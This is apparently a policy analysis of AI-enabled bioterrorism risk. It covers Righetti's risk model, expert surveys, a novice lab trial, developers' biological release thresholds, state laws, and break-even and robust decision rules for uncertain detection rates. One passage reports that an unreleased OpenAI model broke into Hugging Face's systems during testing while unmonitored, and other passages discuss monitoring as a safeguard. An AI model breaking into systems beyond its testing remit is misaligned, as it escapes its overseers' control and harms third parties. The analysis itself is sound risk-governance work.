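The experts had particular trouble with operational success. One expert couldn't separate it from laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined". Another warned that "the person who handles the science may be terrible at operational security issues", which undercuts the idea that laboratory skill makes someone harder to catch. For the least qualified group, the experts' median range was 5.5% to 40%, compared with Righetti's 10% to 70%. Using the geometric midpoint of the experts' range, about 15%, would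 lower the total only from 1.1% to 1.0%.

Multiplying 1.1% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 28,000 deaths a year, twice the 14,000 that Righetti reports. The figures differ because his is the median of many simulations, each of which picks a random value from every factor's range and multiplies them. Half of the results are above 14,000, and some are far above it.

Expected harm, as defined at the start, is the average, whereas 14,000 deaths a year is the median. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for quantities that vary by multiples, the width of Righetti's interval implies an average roughly four times the median, or about 58,000 deaths a year. This is only an approximation, but it shows that the median is a poor estimate of expected harm.

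### The larger survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters that Righetti drew on. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI passed various tests.

The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The forecasters gave similar answers.

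These numbers aren't directly comparable with Righetti's. The survey used a higher death-toll threshold, but it covered all human-caused epidemics, including laboratory accidents, while he considered only deliberate attacks by individuals and very small groups. He suggests that accidents may partly explain why his baseline is about half the experts' 0.3%.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a 1.5% risk for 2028 given that result. But people who misjudged how soon AI would match the virologists may also have misjudged how much this would affect the risk, so they might have changed the 1.5% once they saw the result.

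The summary doesn't estimate how often plotters would be caught. The closest question Righetti reports was about whether graduates could acquire the necessary DNA. The median expert thought only about 10% would succeed, even without mandatory screening. Some experts gave much higher figures, and a few of them cited private tests of suppliers. The question covered graduates in general, not just the few who could go on to make a virus, so it can't provide the rate the model needs.

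The Forecasting Research Institute survey did ask about safeguards, which gives some indirect information about detection. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus. In that scenario, the estimate fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against attempts to get around safety rules and the law required DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders.

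The safeguards would thus remove 68% of the total risk, or almost 90% of the increase that AI caused. Neither figure is a detection rate, because safeguards can also make attempts fail unnoticed or deter people from trying.

The experts were also judging a set of safeguards that doesn't exist yet. The model safeguards included requiring developers to keep the weights of the most advanced models private, but this would not remove the thousands of modified copies already available to download. Many DNA suppliers also still have no legal duty to screen orders. The results support the view that good safeguards could greatly reduce the risk, but they provide little evidence of how much current safeguards reduce it.

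### Evidence from a laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues' 2026 randomised trial, described in the previous section, provides newer evidence on laboratory success. Only 5–7% of the 153 novices completed the core tasks, with or without a mid-2025 AI model.

Righetti's AI scenario requires an increase of 10 percentage points. If the two groups in the trial were about equal in size, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about ±7.5 points. Even if the AI group was the one with the 7% rate, an increase of 10 points would be just outside that margin. For the model that Hong and colleagues tested, the trial is therefore fairly good evidence against Righetti's scenario.

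The trial also makes the survey's 1.5% look less convincing. The experts based that estimate on AI doing well in a written test, and o3 had already passed the test when the trial's model was current. AI's ability to answer questions about experiments evidently didn't greatly improve novices' hands-on work. The experts' estimate could still prove right for newer models.

Righetti's assumption that 1% of graduates could make a virus without further AI help may be too low, because a larger share of the trial's novices managed the core tasks using only the internet. If the true figure for graduates were 5%, the baseline risk would rise from 0.15% to almost 0.3% a year. But the core tasks are only part of the process, and people in an organised trial have more reason to keep going than someone working alone in secret.

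The participants did not have to avoid detection, so the trial provides no evidence about operational success. Better trials of the same kind could narrow the range for laboratory success but would not improve estimates of detection rates.

### The case against putting numbers on it

Some specialists think such models do more harm than good. The methods come from engineering, where analysts estimate how often valves and pumps fail. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in a 2010 paper that these methods can mislead when applied to terrorism because attackers, unlike valves and pumps, gather information and choose what to do in response.

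A committee of the US National Academies raised a similar concern in 2008 about the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk model. It recommended treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe the country's defences. If suppliers or AI companies improve their checks, some plotters will change their behaviour, and a fixed figure such as 74% can't reflect that change.

Forecasts of rare attacks are also almost impossible to check. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, so whether such an attack happened depends on whether crude chemical attacks count. Even with a clear definition, one outcome would be little evidence of whether 50% was a better estimate than 20%.

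Errors can build up when analysts multiply many uncertain factors, as one of Righetti's reviewers complained. The result can also be too low, because people often forget that someone who has passed one difficult stage is more likely than average to pass the next. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and adjusted operational success to correct for it. But the adjustment was itself a judgement, and the different values in his report show that it was hard to estimate.

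Some critics accept numbers but want less weight on them. Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, who study risk analysis, recommend a "semi-quantitative" approach to assessing terrorism risk, which combines rough probabilities with a written account of what analysts don't know. Righetti cites them and discusses the arguments behind each factor at length. But people can still quote his headline figures without those discussions, which makes the difference between 0.6% and 1.0% look more meaningful than it is.

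His main defence is that people make these decisions anyway, and a company that releases a model without estimating the risk still acts as if the risk were acceptable. Writing down the factors lets others see where they disagree and replace a number they don't believe. The mislabelled row and the error in the assassination rate would also have been much harder to find if he had only called the risk "moderate".

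Both sides have a point, but about different uses of the model. The critics are right that 1% a year is not a measurement, and the evidence can't distinguish it from 0.3% or 3%. Comparisons within the model are more reliable, because many of the uncertain factors affect both of the estimates being compared equally. Doubling every group's chance of laboratory success doubles the risk, whether it starts at 0.1% or 10%. Similarly, we can be fairly confident that uncertainty about who would try matters more than uncertainty about who would get caught, unless detection is much better than Righetti thinks or plotters adapt to it in ways his fixed percentages leave out.

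## Do AI developers' release thresholds depend on a detection rate?

A release threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold a model. No major AI developer includes a detection rate in its biological thresholds. Some thresholds still depend on one because they refer to the likelihood or expected amount of harm, both of which depend on how often outsiders stop plotters.

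A *capability threshold* describes what a model can do, such as giving expert laboratory advice. An *uplift threshold* describes how much better people do with the model than without it. A *risk threshold* describes how likely harm is or how much to expect, and it is the only one of the three that needs a value for *d*.

### The developers' thresholds

The table paraphrases thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

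| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Main type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat | Uplift |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production process without human intervention | Capability |
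| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Uplift |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitute for scarce specialists in developing and deploying a new weapon | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift and risk |

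OpenAI built its framework around *severe harm*, which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition doesn't include probability, so an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be severe harm however unlikely it was. Righetti concluded that his main AI scenario would count as severe harm, but he compared an annual average with a definition of how bad an outcome is.

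OpenAI refers to probability when it describes the danger at its High level as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by terrorists and other non-state actors. The frequency of attacks depends on how many people try and how many of them the police or others stop, but OpenAI gives no figure for either. A model reaches High if it helps novices enough, even if the police would catch nearly all of them.

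OpenAI's biological thresholds don't mention evading detection, although its wording on nuclear threats, which it studies but has not yet set formal thresholds for, includes helping someone "while remaining undetected". Its biological tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to release, none of which is avoiding the police.

Anthropic adds a recommended test of probability. When a model can significantly help novices, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. People who are arrested first don't cause the harm, so *d* belongs in that argument. But Anthropic doesn't define "significantly". The test is also a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic expects to meet it but doesn't guarantee that it will. Its own plan is to keep or improve its existing safeguards.

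CB-2 concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates. Without an AI model's help, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that replaced the specialist would also remove a possible informant, so it could lower *d* as well as raise the chance of technical success. A test of the model's scientific skill would measure only the technical gain.

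Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to the formula for expected harm given at the start. Strictly, deciding whether a model adds expected harm on a severe scale requires an assumption about how often plotters are stopped. In practice, the company relied mainly on capability, and judged that its Gemini 3 Pro model was below the threshold because the model's answers weren't complete enough to help plotters much.

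### Detection as a safeguard

Detection has a formal role in OpenAI's framework only after a model has crossed a threshold. Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI has to show at least one of three things for each known route to severe harm: users can't get the dangerous help from the model, monitors would stop them in time, or only trustworthy people have access.

The monitoring claim is that OpenAI could stop malicious users before they did harm on "an unacceptable scale". The company suggests checking how quickly its staff respond and measuring the monitors' recall and *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. It also says it chooses an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. If it has chosen one for the monitors' recall, it has a kind of detection target, but the framework doesn't include the number.

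Even a published target would not give a value for *d*, because it would cover only one check. A monitor that caught someone after three people had fallen ill might also meet OpenAI's standard, but the attempt would count as a miss in *d*.

OpenAI doesn't have to rely on monitoring if it can show that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests. Two models could therefore both qualify for release even if one's developer would notice most plotters and the other's would notice none. That difference would matter a great deal if the refusals later turned out to be weaker than expected.

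Monitoring can also fail because a company has misjudged a model's capability. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

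That incident involved neither biology nor a malicious user, but a biological threshold could fail in a similar way. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model is too weak to help a novice, it may leave out the monitoring that would have revealed the mistake.

### How companies judge that a model has crossed

Companies sometimes treat a threshold as crossed without proof. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy regulators, that it has done this when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a new level. It did so for biology with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

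Companies rarely turn uplift into a judgement about risk, but Anthropic did so in the system card for Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had used a simple quantitative threat model to decide that an uplift of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that an uplift of five or more would add significant risk.

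The result was below the lower cutoff, but the margins of error were wide, and Anthropic applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anyone who calls 2.8 acceptable has to assume roughly how many people try and how many get caught. Anthropic published the cutoffs without those assumptions, so outsiders can't tell how much the cutoffs depend on *d*.

In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had not crossed CB-2, though it said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. The two statements are compatible because a model can help a team without being able to replace the specialist it needs.

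Anthropic had changed its description of CB-2 shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a website that tracks companies' terms, version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, dated 26 May 2026, replaced a description focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with the current one about substituting for specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, not a change of substance. But under the old description, it would probably have been harder to place a model found to give significant help to well-resourced attackers below the threshold. Neither description mentions the chance that someone would catch the attackers.

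### Scales of harm in the law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses a much lower casualty threshold than OpenAI's "thousands of people". It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes harm that results from a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

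Detection could matter because of the word "material". If the police stopped 99.9% of attempts, a developer might argue that the remaining risk was immaterial. The law gives no figure, so it is unclear how high *d* would have to be for the argument to work.

New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. These numbers, like OpenAI's, describe the size of an incident without specifying an acceptable probability for it.

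The companies keep the legal definitions somewhat separate from their own. OpenAI has one document for regulators and another for its internal thresholds. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, which includes existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. It covers the statutory definition elsewhere. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law without posing one under Anthropic's policy.

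The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can do so in words such as "moderate". OpenAI says it currently estimates both for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it doesn't give the figures. Any such estimate includes an assumption about how often people get caught, even if it is unstated.

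### When a threshold can leave out detection

Suppose AI doubles the chance that a biological attempt works technically and changes nothing else. The expected number of attacks then doubles whether outsiders stop 20% or 95% of attempts, because the share that gets past them is the same with and without AI and cancels out of the ratio. A company that only wants to know whether a model makes attacks twice as likely doesn't need to know the detection rate, *d*.

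This no longer works if AI also affects detection. In the earlier example, AI lowered *d* from 80% to 71%, so the share of attempts that went undetected rose from 20% to 29%. If AI also doubles technical success, successful attacks become 2.9 times as likely (2 × 29 / 20), but a laboratory trial would measure only the doubling.

The ratio also doesn't tell a company how many additional attacks to expect. To set a limit on those, it needs something like this:

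**largest acceptable rise in technical success = acceptable extra attacks a year / (attempts a year × (1 − *d*))**

Suppose a company would accept one additional attack a century, or 0.01 a year, and expects two attempts a year. Suppose also that AI doesn't change the number of attempts or *d*.

| Assumed detection rate | Largest acceptable rise in technical success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 percentage points |
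| 50% | 1 point |
| 80% | 2.5 points |
| 95% | 10 points |

A company that allowed a rise of 10 points would be relying on outsiders to stop 95% of attempts, or 97.5% if there were four attempts a year instead of two. These inputs are invented, but every capability or uplift threshold that a company justifies by the risk it prevents depends on a similar combination of inputs.

An outsider can't use a company's release threshold to infer what detection rate it assumes, because a company that trusts the police to detect attempts and one that tolerates more attacks could both choose a threshold of 10 points.

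### The argument over risk thresholds

The best-known compromise comes from *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), in which Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and base release decisions mainly on capability. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide releases directly, though this could change if the estimates improved. They also thought regulators should ultimately define acceptable risk.

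The case for relying on capability thresholds is that a company can test a model's capabilities now, but nobody can measure the detection rate, *d*. A company that wants to release a model could also raise its assumed *d* from 80% to 90%, which would halve the estimated harm, and no outsider could prove the assumption wrong.

On the other hand, a capability threshold doesn't change when conditions outside the model do. If governments required every DNA manufacturer to screen its orders, some models might become safer to release, but the threshold would stay the same. It would also stay the same if plotters moved to unmonitored models and became harder to catch. A threshold that was reasonable when the company set it could therefore become too strict or too lax without anyone noticing.

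I think the compromise is sound, but it works only if companies publish how they calculate the capability threshold from acceptable risk. Without that, nobody can update the threshold when evidence about detection changes, or check whether the company picked a convenient number. Righetti's 2025 model shows that such a calculation is possible and how much its result can vary.

Since then, companies have moved towards making arguments about risk, though mostly without numbers. In its current policy's recommendations to the industry, Anthropic has replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement for strong arguments. It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is, and would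 prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

OpenAI's biological thresholds in the table may change soon. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after concluding that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It was still using the existing definition of that level in September, and its *Safety* page shows no new framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November.

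Two OpenAI posts from 2026 suggest what might replace release thresholds. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September) describes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used for aircraft and nuclear power. It calls them an aspiration because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November), OpenAI says it uses several layers of protection and judges whether the combination is sufficient. Both posts are mainly about controlling the models themselves, but a safety case for biological misuse would face the same problem as any set of overlapping checks, because two layers that catch the same careless people protect much less than two independent ones.

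No developer seems to have published an estimate of how often bioweapon attempts would be detected and stopped. OpenAI's counts of police referrals don't provide one, because they leave out the plotters it missed. Anthropic's Risk Reports would be a natural place for such an estimate, even if it were a wide range with reasons. Under its policy, Anthropic can redact details that could help someone cause harm, and it might decide that a low detection rate is one of them. It could still show the figure to outside reviewers, whose role under the policy is to judge both the company's reasoning and its redactions.

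## How should a release decision be made when the detection rate is so uncertain?

A company has to decide whether to release its model even if all estimates of the detection rate, *d*, are poor. A better estimate often wouldn't change the decision, and a short calculation can show when it would.

### What deep uncertainty means

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" when people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, as a fire insurer does, and "uncertainty" when a situation is too unusual to group with others. Bioweapon attempts are closer to uncertainty, because people can't agree on which past cases to compare them with.

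In their RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty more broadly, as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. All of this applies to a release decision. For example, a vaccine researcher and a police chief might accept the same estimate of *d* and still disagree about whether the model is worth the danger.

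Some economists deny that the distinction between risk and uncertainty is useful. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that his two Labradors also behave as if they had assigned probabilities to mysterious noises, but that behavior doesn't give the probabilities any basis in evidence.

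Sunstein separates pure uncertainty, where people can't assign probabilities, from bounded uncertainty, where they can at least set limits. The detection rate *d* must be between 0% and 100%, and people can often defend a narrower range. Sometimes these limits are enough to settle the decision.

### The detection rate at which the decision changes

Suppose that releasing a model leads to one extra attempt every two years that would kill 150,000 people if nobody intervened. If outsiders never stopped anyone, the release would add 75,000 expected deaths a year. It would add 37,500 at a detection rate of 50% and 7,500 at 90%.

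These numbers are invented. For scale, Righetti estimates that his main AI scenario would add 12,000 deaths a year, after accounting for plotters who fail or get caught by the police.

Now suppose that the company would accept up to 10,000 additional deaths a year. The detection rate at which its decision changes is:

**break-even *d* = 1 − tolerance / expected harm if nobody is stopped**

Here the threshold is 1 − 10,000 / 75,000, or 87%. The company should release the model if it thinks *d* is higher, and otherwise withhold it. The relevant *d* is the share of otherwise successful attempts that are stopped, which may be well below the share of all attempts that are stopped.

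| Expected deaths a year if nobody is stopped | Tolerance | Break-even *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 10,000 | 87% |
| 75,000 | 100 | 99.9% |
| 750 | 10,000 | None, because the harm is acceptable even at 0% |
| 750 | 100 | 87% |

If the company tolerates no more than 100 deaths, outsiders would have to stop all but about one in 750 of the dangerous attempts. No evidence supports a rate near that, so the company should withhold the model. If the release would add only a hundredth of the harm and the tolerance is 10,000 deaths, the company can release the model without knowing *d*, because the release would add about 750 deaths even if outsiders stopped none of the attempts.

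If *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 95%, the release would add between 3,750 and 45,000 deaths a year. A company whose tolerance is below 3,750 should withhold the model, and one whose tolerance is above 45,000 should release it. Better evidence about *d* could therefore change the decision only for a company whose tolerance is between those limits.

Regulators use the same method, called break-even analysis, for security measures whose benefits they can't measure. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security relied on it in much of its recent work on major counter-terrorism rules.

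In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007), for example, examined a proposed rule requiring specific identity documents from people entering the United States by land. They estimated that terrorism cost the country an expected $2.7–5.2 billion a year, so the rule would have to reduce that loss by 7–13% to be worth its cost. If the true loss were half as large, the required reduction would double to 14–26%.

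LaTourrette and Willis warn that a break-even analysis shows what a measure must achieve, not what it will achieve. Likewise, a break-even rate of 87% is not evidence that outsiders stop 87% of attempts. But it lets people debate whether outsiders stop more or less than 87%, which is a more specific question than whether the risk is high.

### What could justify the tolerance?

Accepting 10,000 deaths a year would be indefensible unless the model did at least as much good. It might, for example, help scientists develop vaccines faster or find outbreaks sooner. Withholding such a model would also cause deaths, although nobody could identify the people who died because a vaccine came late.

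Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, tolerating 10,000 deaths requires benefits worth about $83 billion a year beyond what people can already get from existing models. Benefits of $1 billion a year would justify tolerating only about 120 deaths. If the release would add 75,000 deaths with nobody stopped, no plausible value of *d* would be high enough to keep deaths within that limit.

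The benefits are therefore as important to the decision as *d*, and a company has a reason to overestimate them because it earns revenue from a release, while most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on other people. If the company sets the tolerance itself, outsiders should be able to see how it valued the benefits.

### Does it matter how wide the range is?

In this example, each percentage point added to *d* prevents 750 deaths a year, whatever the starting value. If everyone agrees on how likely the different values of *d* are, only their average affects expected harm. An equal chance of 60% or 100% gives 15,000 expected deaths a year, the same as a rate known to be 80%.

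The spread does affect the chance that at least one attack gets through. At the assumed rate, ten attempts that would otherwise work would take about 20 years. If *d* is certainly 80%, outsiders have a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of stopping all ten, so the chance that at least one gets through is 89%.

If *d* is equally likely to be 60% or 100%, the chance that at least one attack gets through is only about 50%, because at least one is almost certain to get through at 60% and none does at 100%. The average number that get through is two in both examples, but when *d* is uncertain, the number is either zero or about four.

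Whether the uncertain case is worse depends on what happens after the first attack. If governments would respond strongly enough to prevent the rest, the uncertain case is better, because it has a smaller chance of a first attack. If several epidemics would overwhelm hospitals in a way that one wouldn't, the uncertain case could be worse.

The average of *d* is also not enough to estimate how many attempts get through if *d* falls when attempts rise. Suppose the police can stop at most nine attempts a year. With 10 attempts, one gets through and *d* is 90%. With 30 attempts, 21 get through and *d* is 30%. If both cases are equally likely, an average of 11 attempts get through a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts (20) by the average share not stopped (40%) gives only 8.

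This matters especially for a model that leads more people to try. In the example, tripling the number of plots multiplies the number that get through by 21. Police could hire more staff, but probably not as quickly as a popular model could spread.

Experts also rarely agree on the average. If one expert's average for *d* is 70% and another's is 95%, the first expects 22,500 deaths a year from the release and would withhold the model, while the second expects 3,750 and would release it. Averaging their figures to 82.5% would produce a clear decision to withhold, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

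### Comparing decision rules

Suppose the model's benefits would save 10,000 lives a year if the company released it. Suppose also that the company's advisers see a 20% chance that the detection rate *d* is 60% and an 80% chance that it is 95%. The average is 88%, just above the break-even rate.

| Choice | Lives lost a year if *d* is 60% | If *d* is 95% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 30,000 | 3,750 | 9,000 |
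| Withhold | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Four well-known decision rules lead to different conclusions.

| Rule | What it recommends here | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value: choose the lowest average loss | Release | People don't agree on the probabilities | Any choice implies some probabilities, so it is better to state them |
| Minimax regret: make the largest possible mistake as small as possible | Withhold | One extreme scenario can change the answer | Critics can challenge that scenario directly |
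| Precaution: choose the option with the least bad worst case | Withhold | It can sacrifice large benefits to avoid a remote danger | Use it only when the danger is credible and avoiding it costs little |
| Robust decision-making: find an option that does reasonably well in all plausible cases | Neither; look for another option | "Reasonably well" and "plausible" are matters of judgement | Others can see those judgements and test different ones |

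Release has a slightly higher expected value than withholding. If the chance that *d* is 60% were 24% instead of 20%, withholding would be better. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely. Lempert and colleagues also expect people with a stake in the outcome to choose probabilities that support what they already want.

Regret is how many more deaths a choice leads to than the best choice would have. Releasing the model when *d* is 60% leads to 20,000 more deaths than withholding it, while withholding it when *d* is 95% leads to 6,250 more than releasing it. Minimax regret, which picks the choice with the smallest worst-case regret, therefore favours withholding. This rule ignores the advisers' view that 95% is four times as likely as 60%, which is a strength only if their view deserves little weight.

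The table uses one of several meanings of precaution, maximin, which compares only the worst cases. Sunstein discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's defence of maximin, which builds on John Rawls. Gardiner would apply it when people can't assign reliable probabilities, care little about what they give up, and face a credible outcome they could hardly accept.

In this example, the company would give up 10,000 lives a year, so the example doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, which fit a model with small benefits much better. Sunstein also points out that two once-standard examples of when to use maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. In the draft *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014), Sunstein recommended some version of maximin only for rare cases in which regulators know too little even for break-even analysis.

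Even decision-makers who are reluctant to use maximin should consider catastrophes. Farber (2022) warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that leaving them out because nobody can quantify their probability could seriously distort the analysis.

### Looking for a better option

Robust decision-making starts from the options instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer to test each option in hundreds to millions of possible futures, look for the ones in which it fails, and try to improve it. Lempert and colleagues find that the options that remain after this testing are often adaptive, meaning people plan from the start to change course as they learn more.

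A company has more choices than releasing a model to everyone or withholding it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the possibilities. Suppose that giving access only to vetted users preserves 60% of the benefits and cuts the harm from misuse by 90%.

Limited access then leads to 4,000 deaths a year from lost benefits, plus 3,000 from misuse if *d* is 60% or 375 if it is 95%. The total is 7,000 or 4,375, with an average of 4,900. Limited access is now the best choice under all four rules. It has the lowest average and the fewest deaths in the worst case, and its largest regret is only 625 lives.

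The case for limited access is also much less sensitive to the probabilities. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. Limited access beats withholding at either value of *d*. It beats full release unless the chance that *d* is 60% falls below about 3%, so the advisers no longer have to agree on whether that chance is 20% or 24%.

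This result depends on how well limited release works. If vetting excluded so many people that only a tenth of the benefits remained, the rules would disagree again. Expected value would favour full release, minimax regret would favour limited access, and precaution would favour withholding.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, found a similar pattern in a computer model of a lake. A town could benefit from adding pollution to the lake, but too much would damage it, perhaps permanently, and nobody knew the limit. Three versions of the robust approach led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be better than optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options to choose from.

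### Releases that can't be undone

A company can withdraw a hosted model or restrict who uses it, but it can't recall published weights. It also can't monitor how people use those weights, so *d* may be lower for them than for the same model on the company's own computers.

Leaving aside the limited release, we can estimate the value of being able to withdraw the model by supposing that the company learns after a year whether *d* is 60% or 95%. If it hosts the model, it can withdraw it at 60% and keep it available at 95%, so the average loss from then on is 5,000 lives a year (0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 3,750). If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model, and the average loss stays at 9,000 lives a year.

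If the company waited a year before publishing, 1,000 more people would die in that year, on average, than if it published at once. Waiting would then save 4,000 lives in each later year, but only if the company learned the answer. If it learned nothing, waiting would only delay the benefits. Sunstein quotes a US government guideline that makes the same point about regulation: agencies can defer a decision until they have better data, but the delay has drawbacks.

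The company would learn very little from a trial period without an attack. At the assumed rate of one dangerous attempt every two years, the chance that none gets through in six months is about 90% if *d* is 60% and 99% if *d* is 95%. Six months without an attack should therefore lower the probability that *d* is 60% only from 20% to about 19%. The company needs other evidence to decide when to move a staged release to the next stage.

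It also helps to agree in advance on what the company will do with that evidence. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that plans based on a forecast tend to fail under deep uncertainty because people either can't agree on the forecast or trust it too much. People who disagree about probabilities can still say what they would do if certain things happened. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies, governments and others would file their planned responses.

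A company might promise to extend access beyond vetted users only if covert tests show that DNA suppliers catch at least 70% of dangerous orders, and to restrict access again if the share falls below that. The right trigger is hard to set because, as Mengesha notes, false alarms make people want to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm build up.

Withholding a model may also prevent less harm than it seems. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, releasing another might add only a tenth as much harm. Even with nobody stopped, that would be 7,500 deaths a year, so the added harm is below the company's tolerance at any value of *d*. But if each company expects the others to publish, they may all use this argument to justify releasing models that none of them would have released alone.

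### Which measurements would change the decision?

More information is useful to a decision only if some possible result would change it. In the original example, a company with a tolerance of 100 deaths would learn nothing useful from a study that narrowed *d* from 40–95% to 75–85%. The same study could settle the decision for a company with a tolerance of 10,000, because its break-even rate of 87% is within the old range but above the new one. That company should then withhold the model.

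Covert tests of DNA suppliers could affect the decision. Suppose other checks stop 70% of the dangerous attempts, 80% of the rest involve ordering DNA, and suppliers catch plotters independently of the other checks. If tests show that suppliers catch 90% of dangerous orders, *d* is 92% and the company can release the model. If they catch only 30%, *d* is 77% and it should withhold the model. The decision changes when suppliers catch about 69% of dangerous orders.

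The same tests would be much less useful for a model that mainly helped people make ricin, since that doesn't involve ordering DNA. Even for viruses, the result depends on the assumed 70%, which is harder to test.

Published outcomes of police referrals would matter mainly for hosted models. In the earlier example, half of all attempts used a monitored model, and the monitor flagged 80% of those. If other checks stop 80% of attempts independently of the monitoring, follow-up would have to stop about 83% of flagged attempts for *d* to reach the break-even rate. If follow-up stopped only 30%, *d* would be 82%.

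A low follow-up rate would show that monitoring couldn't justify the release, but a high rate would be less conclusive because it leaves out the plotters the monitor missed.

Better reporting of attempts might be more valuable than either, because it would also help to estimate the 75,000 deaths a year that the release would add if nobody were stopped. With a tenth as many dangerous attempts, that number would be 7,500, which is acceptable at any *d*. With ten times as many, it would be 750,000, and the break-even rate would rise to 98.7%. Righetti's range for how many science and engineering graduates would try is wide enough to include both.

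Police forces could report their cases confidentially to a central body, including how capable the suspects were and how they came to police attention. These reports wouldn't include attempts that failed without anyone noticing, but those do no harm. The number of capable people who try matters most for the release decision, and even a few well-documented cases would be useful evidence.

How much these measurements help also depends on the company's options. In the example with two possible values of *d*, learning the true value would save an average of 4,000 lives a year if the company can choose only between full release and withholding. If it can also offer limited access, learning the true value would save an average of only 500, because limited access works fairly well in either case.
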